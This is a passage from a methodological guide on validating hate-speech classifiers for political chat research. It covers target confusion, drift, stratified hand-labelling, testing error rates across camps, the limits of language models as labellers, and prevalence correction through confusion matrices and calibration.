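To find these false alarms, researchers can count the hashtags and repeated phrases in the flagged messages. If a few campaign slogans make up much of the count, they should read a sample of the messages containing each slogan. A quick test is to add slogans from both camps to a neutral sentence, such as "Polls open at seven", and see which ones change the classifier's label.

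### The wrong target

A classifier can correctly detect hate but assign it to the wrong group. In "My Muslim neighbor is right, women can't run a country," the writer attacks women and mentions a Muslim approvingly. A classifier may still label the target as religion, because group names appear so often in hateful training examples. Yoder and colleagues cite research showing that classifiers often learn to associate these names with hate.

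Ethnicity, nationality and religion are especially easy to confuse. In the Cardiff model's scheme, "Send the Arabs home" belongs under racism and "Send the Muslims home" under religion, although the same person may write both about the same people. If a message attacks two groups, a single label omits one of them.

Recent language models also identify the target of abuse less accurately than its type. Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Impact*, tested eight models on 1,200 Persian posts. The best, Grok 4.6, had a macro-F1 of 0.83 when it sorted posts into hate speech, offensive language, dangerous speech and harmless. When it identified which of 12 groups a harmful post attacked, its F1 was 0.71 over all labels and 0.66 when every group counted equally. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.58 and 0.23 on the same task, so it did very badly on rare groups. The reference labels came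 from another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and people checked only 100 posts, so the scores partly measure agreement with Gemini.

These errors can leave the total number of messages labeled hateful unchanged. In this example, which uses invented numbers, people and a classifier label the same 10,000 messages, of which 300 are hateful. The rows show the people's labels and the columns show the classifier's.

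| | Sexism | Racism | Religion | Not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on women | 80 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 100 |
| Attacks on ethnic groups | 5 | 80 | 0 | 15 | 100 |
| Attacks on religious groups | 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 15 | 25 | 10 | 9,650 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 160 | 40 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 300 messages, which matches the actual number of hateful messages. Of those flagged, 250 are hateful, so precision and recall for hate as a whole are both 83%. These scores would satisfy a researcher who checked only whether each message was hateful.

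The breakdown is badly wrong, however. The three kinds of attack are equally common, but the classifier reports four times as much racism as religious hate. It flags 80 of the 100 attacks on religious groups and labels 50 of those 80 as racism. If attacks on Muslims doubled during a campaign, the chart would mostly show a rise in racism. The sexism total is correct only because the classifier misses or mislabels 20 attacks on women and labels 20 other messages as sexism.

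Merging the racism and religion classes would solve most of the problem here, because the classifier assigns a total of 200 messages to them and there are 200 racist or religious attacks. The study could no longer compare racism with religious hate, but it would avoid reporting a difference that the classifier created.

A simple check is to search each class for words typical of another. Many messages about mosques in the racism class, or a large "other" class full of attacks on a listed group, suggest confusion between targets. If merging two classes removes a difference between the camps, the researcher shouldn't rely on the finer breakdown.

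When a language model explains its labels, researchers can check the explanations too. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores explanations partly by whether they connect the named group to the hateful content, and gives no credit for a group that the explanation merely mentions. It also masks the words that the model quoted as evidence and measures how much the model's estimated probability of hate changes. In the example about the neighbor, an explanation that names Muslims but quotes "women can't run a country" would be worth checking. A well-argued explanation can still name the wrong group, so these scores are most useful for choosing which messages a person should read.

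### From tweets to chat

All of these errors may become more common when researchers apply a classifier to a platform it wasn't trained on. The Cardiff models were trained only on tweets, whereas members of a chat channel answer each other in fragments and share in-jokes. Many Discord members also play games, and "We wiped out the Germans again last night" is harmless from someone who plays a Second World War game, but a classifier trained on tweets may label it as hatred of a nationality.

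When Leonardelli and colleagues applied classifiers trained on data from other platforms to their Telegram messages, the results were poor in both Italian and Polish. The Italian training data came from four datasets about particular targets, such as women or religious groups, and part of the Polish data concerned cyberbullying, which includes milder abuse. Some of the poor performance may therefore come from different definitions of hate speech rather than the change of platform. A team that downloads a ready-made classifier faces both differences.

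If a server's gaming channel has a higher flagged share than its politics channel, the classifier may be flagging ordinary game talk as hate speech. Excluding the gaming channel would reduce these errors, but members talk about games in political channels too.

### From one year to the next

Drift is a change over time in language or topics that changes a classifier's error rates. *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) studied it in Italian tweets about immigrants. The performance of AlBERTo, an encoder for Italian, depended heavily on how much time separated its training tweets from the test tweets. Training data from a suitable period improved its results, and it needed fewer labelled tweets than a traditional classifier. According to *HALTT* (2026), studies consistently find that performance drops sharply on data from a distant period.

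It is less clear how much this problem affects newer language models. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For most models, F1 fell for hateful posts and rose for harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that the models rely on old meanings, as with "gammon", a word for ham that became a British political insult.

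Their published scores suggest another explanation for much of this decline, which is that hateful posts were rarer in the 2022 data. FLAN-T5-small correctly identified no hateful posts in any year. If it labelled everything harmless, its scores imply that about 50% of the 2017 posts were hateful but only 29% of the 2022 posts. Precision is lower when hateful posts are rarer, and this lowers F1. Even if GPT-4o's error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, its F1 would have dropped to about 0.63 in 2022. On the same assumption about FLAN-T5-small, GPT-4o seems to have become no worse at finding hateful posts, with recall of about 81% in both years, but slightly worse at recognizing harmless ones, with a false-positive rate that rose from about 31% to 36%.

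A second experiment gives cleaner evidence. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of sentences in which a recently coined word replaces an older expression with the same meaning, so the label should not change. But 6 of the 20 models changed it in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. Cardiff NLP's models changed it in only 0.3%, but their labels were mostly wrong, with a macro-F1 of 0.29 on these sentences.

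Models that do well on standard tests don't necessarily handle change well. Model rankings on HateCheck and three other benchmarks had a slightly negative correlation with rankings on the Reddit posts, but the uncertainty range was wide and included zero.

When Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in July 2024, people who wanted to insult the candidate needed new insults, such as nicknames and jokes about her sex or background. A classifier trained on older messages may miss some of these. The Cardiff model came out in 2023, so its training tweets can't include any from this stage of the campaign.

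The harmless messages changed too. Members who had been arguing about Biden's age now had reason to ask whether a woman could win, how Black voters would react or whether Indian Americans would turn out. Words such as "woman", "Black" and "Indian" are common in hateful training examples, so false alarms for sexism and racism can increase even if nobody has become more hateful. Members who quote an insult to condemn it cause more false alarms. New insults that the classifier misses lower the flagged share while false alarms raise it, so a steady share doesn't show that the amount of hate stayed the same.

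Drift may be the cause when the share of flagged messages jumps on the same day in every server group and most of the newly flagged messages contain the same new name or topic. A real wave of hate could produce the same pattern, so people need to label messages from before and after the jump to tell which it is.

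## Checking the classifier on the chat under study

To find out how often a classifier makes these errors in a particular chat, people have to label some of the chat's messages by hand. They must use this validation sample to measure the errors separately for each server group and period, because the study compares them.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Most classifiers come with a score from a published dataset, which can greatly overstate how well they perform on other text. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Three people labelled each tweet. Publicly available classifiers had an average precision (a summary of precision across all thresholds) of 87.2% on HateCheck and 40% on academic datasets, but only 9.4% on the random tweets.

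Much of this gap arises because hate is rare in ordinary posts. On average, 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, compared with 41% to 53% of the examples in the three benchmark datasets that Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) prepared for their tests in *Self-Train, Then Buy*. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 3%. If 4,000 of 10,000 posts are hateful, it correctly flags 3,000 and wrongly flags 180, so its precision is 94%. If only 100 are hateful, it correctly flags 75 and wrongly flags 297, and its precision falls to 20%.

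Error rates also change from one dataset to another. When Shubeli and colleagues trained an encoder on one of their three datasets and tested it on another, the AUC averaged 0.672, where guessing would score 0.5. Differences in how common hate is can't explain this, because they don't affect AUC. Different definitions of hate probably explain part of it. In one dataset, 70% of the "hateful" tweets were ones that most labellers had called merely offensive, but Shubeli and colleagues left such posts out of another.

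A classifier trained on one platform still needs to be checked on another, even if the two platforms are similar. Buzelin and colleagues point out that the tweets used to train their classifier are short and informal, like Discord messages, but they don't describe checking its results against hand-labelled messages.

### Steps

1. **Fix the definition and the classifier.** The team writes down the labelling rules, model version, threshold and any prompt before labelling starts. A later change to the model, such as Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective, makes the measured error rates obsolete. Messages that the team used to train the classifier or improve a prompt can't be in the validation sample, because the classifier will do unusually well on them.

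2. **Draw messages from every server group and period.** A simple random sample would come mostly from the largest group. Of the 32.7 million user messages in the Discord study, about 521,000 came from Democratic-aligned servers and 556,000 from Republican-aligned ones. A random 1,000 would include about 16 and 17 of these. The team should instead sample each group and period separately, taking both flagged and unflagged messages, and record how many messages it sampled from.

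3. **Hide the group, date and classifier label.** Knowing that the classifier flagged a message can influence labellers, just as knowing which side it came from can, so flagged and unflagged messages belong in one shuffled list. Some messages reveal their origin anyway, for example by praising a candidate. Asking labellers to guess the server group after each label shows how well the blinding worked.

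4. **Show enough of the thread.** Labellers could see, for example, the previous ten messages and any message that the sender replied to, with the one to label clearly marked. They need this context even if the classifier doesn't get it, because the aim is to find out what the message meant. They also need a "can't tell" option.

5. **Use at least two labellers.** They work independently, and a third person settles disagreements. Tonneau and colleagues trained their labellers on rounds of 100 posts until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. All three then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, though kappa or alpha is more informative when most messages are harmless.

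6. **Make a confusion matrix for each group and period.** It should have a row and a column for every target class, so that it also shows attacks that the classifier assigned to the wrong group.

### Finding the hate that the classifier missed

Precision is fairly easy to measure because many flagged messages are hateful, but missed hate is much harder to find. If 0.3% of unflagged messages are hateful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about three. Tonneau and colleagues' labellers read 20,000 Kenyan tweets and found 31 hateful ones.

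Three hateful messages in a sample of unflagged ones are too few for a useful estimate of recall. Suppose a server group has 5,000 flagged messages, of which 3,000 are hateful, and 500,000 unflagged ones. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged messages contains three hateful ones, the classifier missed an estimated 1,500, which gives a recall of 67%. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged messages that are hateful runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, or from about 300 to 4,400 messages, so recall could be anywhere from 41% to 91%.

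Sampling by score band makes better use of the same labels. The team sorts unflagged messages by the classifier's hate score (for a seven-class model, the sum of the six hate probabilities) and takes extra messages from the bands where hate is more likely. It then weights the results to undo the oversampling:

estimated missed hate = Σₖ Nₖ × hₖ / nₖ,

where Nₖ is the number of unflagged messages in band k, nₖ is the number that people labelled, and hₖ is the number they found hateful. Dividing the result by the total number of unflagged messages gives the missed share. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels:

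| Hate score | Unflagged messages | Labelled | Found hateful | Messages each label represents | Estimated missed hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 450,000 | 400 | 0 | 1,125 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 40,000 | 300 | 3 | 133 | 400 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 300 | 30 | 33 | 1,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 1,000 | 33 | | 1,400 |

The labellers now find 33 hateful messages instead of three, and estimated recall is 3,000 / 4,400 = 68%. If the true rates of hateful messages in the bands are 0.02%, 1% and 10%, the standard error of the estimated number of missed messages is about 430, compared with 860 for a simple random sample.

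Without the weights, the estimate of recall would be too high, because unflagged messages make up too small a share of the sample. Suppose the team also labels 200 flagged messages and finds 120 of them hateful. The raw counts then give a recall of 120 / 153 = 78%. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) warn against reading such rates directly from a sample drawn by score.

The lowest band remains a problem because a single hateful message among its 400 labels would add 1,125 to the missed total and reduce recall to 54%. Even if none of the 400 is hateful, the rest of the band may contain some hate. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of labels, which is 0.75% here, or about 3,400 messages. Much veiled hate is probably in this band, so it needs a large share of the labels even though reading its messages will seem like a waste of time.

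For a fixed number of labels n, Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error:

nₖ = n × WₖSₖ / Σᵢ WᵢSᵢ, with Sₖ = √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)),

where Wₖ is the band's share of the messages and pₖ is the expected share of hateful messages in it. With the true rates above, it would assign 477, 298 and 225 labels to the three bands. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, used this method to estimate how many Reddit comments are political. They had to guess pₖ in advance, so they took at least 50 comments from each of ten bands in case the guesses were wrong.

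The gain from sampling by score band depends on how well the scores separate the target text from the rest. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a test at the Reserve Bank of Australia with a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014. Most paragraphs about wages scored above 0.9. Scores probably separate hateful chat messages less clearly, so the gain there will probably be smaller.

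Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. The team can therefore form the bands with any model, including a language model that recognizes veiled hate better than the classifier under test.

### How many messages to label

The 95% margin of error for a proportion p from n randomly chosen messages is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). If people label 200 flagged messages and find 60% of them hateful, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 7 percentage points. With 100 labels, it is almost 10 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels.

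The number of messages to check grows quickly when a study makes many comparisons. Three server groups, three periods and six hate classes make 54 cells, so checking 100 flagged messages from each means checking 5,400. If two people each spend 30 seconds on every message, that takes 90 hours of work in total. Measuring recall also requires checking unflagged messages, and 1,000 from each of the nine combinations of group and period would add 9,000.

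Some cells may contain fewer than 100 flagged messages. If the classifier assigned 0.05% of the Democratic-aligned messages on Discord to one class, it would flag about 260 messages over the whole study, or fewer than 90 per period. In such cells, the team can label every flagged message, which removes the sampling error but not the labellers' mistakes.

Merging cells saves work at a cost:

| Merged | Cells | Labels, at 100 per cell | Cost |
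|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 5,400 | None |
| Every class except sexism and racism | 27 | 2,700 | No separate error rates for religion, disability, sexual orientation or other |
| All six hate classes | 9 | 900 | No error rates by target |
| The three periods | 18 | 1,800 | Assumes that the error rates stayed the same all year |
| The three server groups | 18 | 1,800 | Assumes that the error rates are the same in every camp |

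Merging the server groups is the worst choice for a study that compares them, because researchers can no longer use the sample to check whether the classifier's error rates differ between groups. Merging periods is almost as risky when new insults appear with a new candidate. Merging classes is safer if the paper also merges them in its results.

Another option is to use most of the labels to check the main claim. If the question is whether sexism rose more in one camp than in the other after a change of candidate, the team needs only four cells, covering sexism in each camp before and after the change. With 400 labels per cell, or 1,600 in total, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points in each. The team can check the other classes with fewer labels and present those results as tentative.

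### Testing whether errors differ between camps

A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose people label 10,000 messages from each of two camps and find 300 hateful messages in each:

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful and flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Hateful but missed | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless but flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 9,600 | 9,500 |
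| Flagged share | 2% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 33% | 67% |

Camp B appears twice as hateful as camp A, although both have the same amount of hate. The pooled accuracy of 97% doesn't reveal this error. Checking only the flagged messages wouldn't reveal it either, because precision is 50% in both camps.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that a comparison is unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero within every group being compared. In the example they don't, since the classifier flags 100 messages too few in camp A and 100 too many in camp B. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a labeller with 95% accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to what the study compares.

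To test for unequal errors, the team calculates the same rate in both camps and puts a confidence interval around the difference. Rajadesingan and colleagues found such a difference among comments with a classifier score between 0.6 and 0.7. People judged 69.5% of those from political communities to be political (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 48.5% of those from other communities (standard error 3.2 points).

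1. The difference is 69.5 − 48.5 = 21 points.
2. Its standard error is √(2.7² + 3.2²) = 4.2 points.
3. The 95% interval is 21 ± 1.96 × 4.2, or about 13 to 29 points.

The interval excludes zero, so the same score meant something different in the two kinds of community. Similarly, Wu and Resnick found that a comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter.

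A test can find no significant difference between the camps even when the classifier's errors do differ. With 200 flagged messages from each camp and a precision of around 60%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 14 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 5 points, it would need about 1,500 flagged messages from each camp. A confidence interval for the gap is therefore more informative than a statement that the difference was "not significant".

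The team should test recall and the false-positive rate as well as precision, because precision also depends on how common hate is in each camp. If the study claims that hate rose, the team also has to compare each camp's error rates before and after the event.

These calculations assume that every message is independent, but chat messages often aren't. If 80 of the 200 messages come from one member who keeps repeating a joke, the sample contains much less information than 200 independent messages would. Researchers can get a more realistic interval by repeatedly resampling whole authors, or whole servers if there are enough of them, and recalculating the difference each time.

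### Language models as labellers

A language model could do most of this labelling quickly and cheaply. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* that models can classify thousands of posts in minutes. Labelling 5,400 messages with GPT-6 Sol would cost about $6 at the price Paschalides and colleagues paid for short texts, and more if the threads were included.

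The choice of model or prompt can determine the finding. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research, three of them on hate speech. They formed 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels, then with labels that 18 language models produced using several prompts per task.

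The best models led to a wrong conclusion roughly 31% of the time, and the smallest models roughly 50%. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels showed no significant difference in 32% of cases and a difference in the opposite direction in 4%.

By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could usually get the result they wanted. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this still happened for 70%. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

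These figures may overstate the problem for a careful study today. Crossing the usual significance threshold was enough for Baumann and colleagues to count a conclusion as wrong, and results close to that threshold were the least reliable. They also treated the human labels as correct, after removing texts on which people disagreed. GPT-4o and the other models they tested are now well behind the best ones. Better models made fewer errors, but moving from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to the 70-billion one only reduced the risk from 37% to 32%. But false findings could be more common in a study of millions of messages, because with so much data even a slight bias produces a statistically significant difference.

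Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false positives, but they missed more real differences. The result for 100 human labels doesn't carry over easily to rare hate, because if 1% of messages are hateful, 100 random ones will contain about one, too few to show any difference between camps.

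*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) questions whether human labels should be the standard. Before language models existed, the paper says, it was reasonable to assume that people come closer to a text's meaning than any algorithm. The objection has some force, since people overlook jokes, get tired and disagree. A good model may well apply a written rule more consistently than a crowd worker. But Casanova and colleagues ask whether models apply the researcher's definition or their own, and a team needs human labels to answer that for its own rules.

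Using one model to check another can also hide errors that both make. If both label friendly uses of slurs as hate, they will agree, and the classifier's precision will look higher than it is. Having people review only the messages on which the models disagree would miss this error.

It is safer for the language model to sort the messages into score bands and for people to label a random sample from each band. If the model must supply some validation labels, people should also label a random sample of the messages it labelled in every group and period, including those on which it seems certain. The team should choose several models and prompts in advance and report the comparison for all of them. If the camp rated more hateful depends on the prompt, the data don't show which camp is more hateful.

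### What a paper should report

- The definition of hate, the full labelling rules, and the classifier's version, threshold and date of use.
- The number of messages in each server group, period and score band, and how many of them people labelled.
- How many people labelled each message, what they could see, how often they agreed, how often they chose "can't tell", and how well they could guess the server group.
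- A confusion matrix for each group and period, with both raw and weighted counts.
- Precision, recall and the false-positive rate for each group and period, with confidence intervals.
- The differences in these rates between camps and between periods, also with intervals.
- Which cells the team merged, and whether it decided to do so before seeing the results.
- Every model, prompt and setting the team tried, including the ones it rejected, and how it made the choice. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices publicly before the analysis.
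- The main comparison with labelling error included in its margin of uncertainty, a step covered in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).
- The human and model labels and the analysis code, as far as the members' privacy allows.

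## From flagged messages to an estimate of prevalence

When hateful messages are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even at a low false-positive rate. Researchers can correct the number of flagged messages using the error rates from the validation sample, provided those rates hold for the server group and period being studied.

### The arithmetic of rare hate

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The table shows its results on 100,000 messages as the prevalence of hate speech varies.

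| Prevalence | Hateful messages | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 | 80% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 720 | 1,980 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 360 | 1,990 | 15% | 2.35% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 72 | 1,998 | 3% | 2.07% |

Precision falls as hate becomes rarer, and the flagged share changes little even when the true rates of hate differ substantially. A server where 1% of messages are hateful has twice the rate of one where 0.5% are, but its flagged share is only 15% higher. A small difference in the false-positive rate matters more. On the server with 0.5% hate, raising the false-positive rate from 2% to 2.5% would raise the flagged share by half a percentage point. Hate would have to more than double to produce the same rise.

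### The correction formula

Let p be prevalence, q the flagged share, r recall and f the false-positive rate. Hateful messages make up a share p of the total, and the classifier flags a share r of them. Harmless messages make up 1 − p, and it flags a share f of those. The flagged share is therefore

q = r p + f (1 − p).

Collecting the terms with p gives q − f = p (r − f), so

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

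For the row with 0.5% hate, this gives (0.0235 − 0.02) / (0.72 − 0.02) = 0.0035 / 0.70 = 0.5%, as it should.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the authors of a 1978 paper, and use it to correct for faulty medical tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out how uncertain it is. If the classifier labels N messages and people label a separate random sample of n, the variance of the estimate is approximately

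[ q(1 − q) / N + ( (1 − p) f(1 − f) + p r(1 − r) ) / n ] / (r − f)².

With millions of classified messages, the term with N is close to zero, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hand labels. For the classifier above, with hand labels on a random sample of 2,000 messages, an estimate of 0.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, which makes it nearly useless.

Dividing by (r − f)² greatly increases the variance when the classifier is poor. If recall (r) is 30% and the false-positive rate (f) is 20%, the division multiplies the variance by 100. If the two rates are equal, the flagged share is the same at every prevalence, so the correction is impossible.

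The estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is below the measured false-positive rate. If a team measured f as 2.5% when it was really 2%, the estimate for the server with 0.5% hate would be −0.2%. A negative estimate means that either hate is too rare for the sample to detect or the measured rate doesn't fit this chat. It's better to report the negative estimate with its interval than to replace it with zero, because replacing only the negative estimates would push up the average across many servers.

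In the chat that the validation sample came from, there is a simpler route that doesn't use the false-positive rate:

prevalence = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × missed share.

In the example, this is 2.35% × 15.3% + 97.65% × 0.14%, which again comes to 0.5%. A few hundred hand-labelled flagged messages are enough to measure precision fairly well, but a team can't reuse that precision for a month with much more or less hate.

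### Several targets

With several target classes, a matrix of rates replaces r and f. The example of confused targets in an earlier section, where a classifier labelled half of all attacks on religious groups as racism, gives these rates:

| Classifier's label | Attacks on women | Attacks on ethnic groups | Attacks on religious groups | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 80% | 5% | 0% | 0.15% |
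| Racism | 5% | 80% | 50% | 0.26% |
| Religion | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0.10% |
| Not hate | 15% | 15% | 20% | 99.5% |

If M is this matrix, **p** the list of true shares and **q** the list of shares in the classifier's output, then **q** = M**p** and **p** = M⁻¹**q**. Software does the inversion, but a small case can be solved by hand. Suppose the classifier labels 100 of 10,000 messages in the following month as sexism, 210 as racism and 70 as religion.

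1. About 9,600 messages are harmless, so the matrix implies about 15 false alarms for sexism, 25 for racism and 10 for religion.
2. The other 60 messages labelled religion are 30% of the attacks on religious groups, so there were 200 such attacks.
3. The classifier put half of those 200 under racism. Without them and the 25 false alarms, 85 messages labelled racism remain. Without its 15 false alarms, sexism also has 85.
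4. Attacks on women and on ethnic groups must account for both figures. With 100 of each, the classifier would label 80 + 5 = 85 as sexism and 85 as racism, which fits.

In the original month there were 100 attacks of each kind, and the classifier's totals were 100, 160 and 40. Attacks on religious groups then doubled while racism held steady, but a chart of the raw totals would show racism rising by 50 messages, more than any other class.

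The correction becomes unstable when the classifier barely distinguishes two targets. Here it labels only 30% of religious attacks as religious, so 10 extra messages in the religion class raise the estimate for religious attacks by 33 and lower the one for ethnic attacks by 21. If it assigned labels to both kinds of attack in the same proportions, M would have two identical columns and no inverse. Negative estimates appear when a class has fewer messages than its expected number of false alarms, which is 10 for religion here. Merging the two targets usually solves both problems.

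Estimating the matrix also takes many labels, because each hate column has several percentages to estimate from attacks on that target. When such attacks are rare, finding enough of them can mean labelling thousands of messages.

### A false rise in sexism

Suppose a woman enters the race in July. The share of messages that are really sexist stays at 0.4%, and the classifier's recall stays at 70%. But members now write many harmless messages about women and the presidency, and its false-positive rate for sexism rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. For every 100,000 messages:

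| | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist messages | 400 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 280 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 299 |
| Flagged share | 0.38% | 0.58% |
| Precision | 74% | 48% |

The flagged share rises by just over 50% although sexism hasn't changed. Correcting each month with its own rates removes the false rise:

- June: (0.38 − 0.1) / (70 − 0.1) = 0.40%
- August: (0.58 − 0.3) / (70 − 0.3) = 0.40%

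If the team labelled messages only in June and used June's rates for both months, its estimate for August would be (0.58 − 0.1) / (70 − 0.1) = 0.69%. Sexism would seem to have risen by about 70%, a larger false increase than the uncorrected figures show. Subtracting June's false alarms from both months leaves August's extra false alarms in the estimate, and the increase is then measured against a smaller June figure.

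The team is unlikely to notice the change by labelling 1,000 random harmless messages from each month, because it would expect only one false alarm in June and three in August. Labelling 100 flagged messages from each month works much better, because the drop in precision from 74% to 48% is about twice the margin of error for the difference. Precision would also drop if real sexism became rarer, but then the flagged share would fall instead of rising.

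### Calibration

The correction formula uses only whether a message was flagged, not its score. If the threshold is 0.5, a message scored 0.51 counts the same as one scored 0.99, although the first is probably less likely to be hateful.

Calibration keeps the classifier's scores and converts them into probabilities. People label a sample of messages from each score band, and the share they find hateful becomes the probability for every message in that band. If they label 100 messages scored between 0.8 and 0.9 and find 35 hateful, each unread message in that band counts as 0.35 of a hateful message. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the number of messages gives the estimated prevalence. A graph of the probabilities against the scores is called a calibration curve. Researchers can also fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the labels. This method, called Platt scaling, needs fewer labels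 but assumes that the S shape is right.

Calibrate-Extrapolate, Wu and Resnick's framework, has two phases. In the calibration phase, researchers label messages from one dataset, such as a single month, and estimate how the classifier's scores relate to the true labels. In the extrapolation phase, they run the same classifier on other months and estimate prevalence from its scores, without labeling more messages by hand. Extrapolation works only if something stays the same between the datasets, and researchers can choose between two assumptions about what does.

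- **A stable calibration curve.** A message with a given score is as likely to be hateful in August as in June. The researcher applies June's probabilities to August's scores.
- **Stable score distributions.** Hateful messages receive the same spread of scores in both months, and so do harmless ones. Only the mix of the two has changed. The researcher tries every prevalence from 0 to 100% and keeps the one whose blend best matches August's scores. With a single threshold, this is the correction formula with June's recall and false-positive rate.

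Wu and Resnick tested both assumptions on simulated data with a strong and a weak classifier. The last two columns show the estimates.

| Classifier | What really stayed stable | True prevalence | Assuming a stable curve | Assuming stable distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Distributions | 60% | 53% | 60% |
| Weak | Distributions | 60% | 24% | 61% |
| Strong | Curve | 60% | 58% | 63% |
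| Weak | Curve | 33% | 33% | 98% |

Even the weak classifier gave an accurate estimate under the right assumption. The wrong assumption made its estimate useless but put the strong classifier's off by only a few points. The direction of the errors was also predictable. Assuming a stable curve understates changes, because the estimate can't fall outside the curve's range. If June's probabilities run from 20% to 60%, no month's estimate can be above 60%. Assuming stable distributions exaggerates changes and can push the estimate to 0 or 100%.

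Neither assumption holds in the sexism example, because the new false alarms change both the precision of the flags and the scores that harmless messages receive. Using June's precision and missed share for August gives an estimate of 0.55%, and using June's recall and false-positive rate gives 0.69%. Both are well above the true prevalence of 0.40%, so the true value doesn't have to lie between them.

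### Toxicity on three platforms

Wu and Resnick applied the framework to comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They took the same number of comments about each story from every platform, so a story that drew unusual anger on one site wouldn't distort the comparison. Crowd workers labelled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, with five workers labelling each comment. Wu and Resnick then used Perspective's scores to estimate the share of comments that were toxic in every week of 2022. They put it at 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit.

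The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. In late 2022, Twitter/X was estimated to be more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed to have stayed stable, but less toxic if the score distributions were assumed to have stayed stable. A study comparing two political camps could also reach opposite conclusions depending on which assumption it made.

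When Perspective began to return lower scores in May 2022, the estimates based on stable distributions dropped at once. Those based on a stable curve changed only slightly, because Wu and Resnick had used the same labelled comments to fit a separate curve for the new version. Real toxicity probably didn't change that week, so they consider the stable curve more believable for these data. This is some evidence about how the two methods handle a change in the classifier, but it doesn't show that the curve would stay the same if people talked about different things.

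Without such an accident, they suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent classifier. If both classifiers give similar estimates under one assumption but not the other, the first assumption is more plausible. Labelling a new sample from a later month is a more direct test. In an election study, the obvious time to do this is right after an event that changes the conversation, such as a new candidate entering the race.

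### The same score in different communities

A calibration curve can also differ between communities in the same month, as it did for the political-content classifier that Rajadesingan and colleagues used on subreddits, Reddit's communities. The gap was widest at scores between 0.5 and 0.6, where people judged 47.5% of comments from political subreddits to be political, compared with 18.9% of those from other subreddits.

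They therefore built two curves. Labeling comments from all 30,899 subreddits wasn't feasible, so they gave each subreddit the curve of the type whose score distribution was more similar to its own.

Using the right curve, they estimated that about 9% of comments in the non-political subreddits were political, but the same scores would have given about 26% with the curve from the political subreddits. The gap may be unusually large because they had trained the classifier to recognize which type of subreddit a comment came from, rather than whether it was political. Still, the Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned server groups each need their own curve, because a shared one could create a difference between them or hide one.

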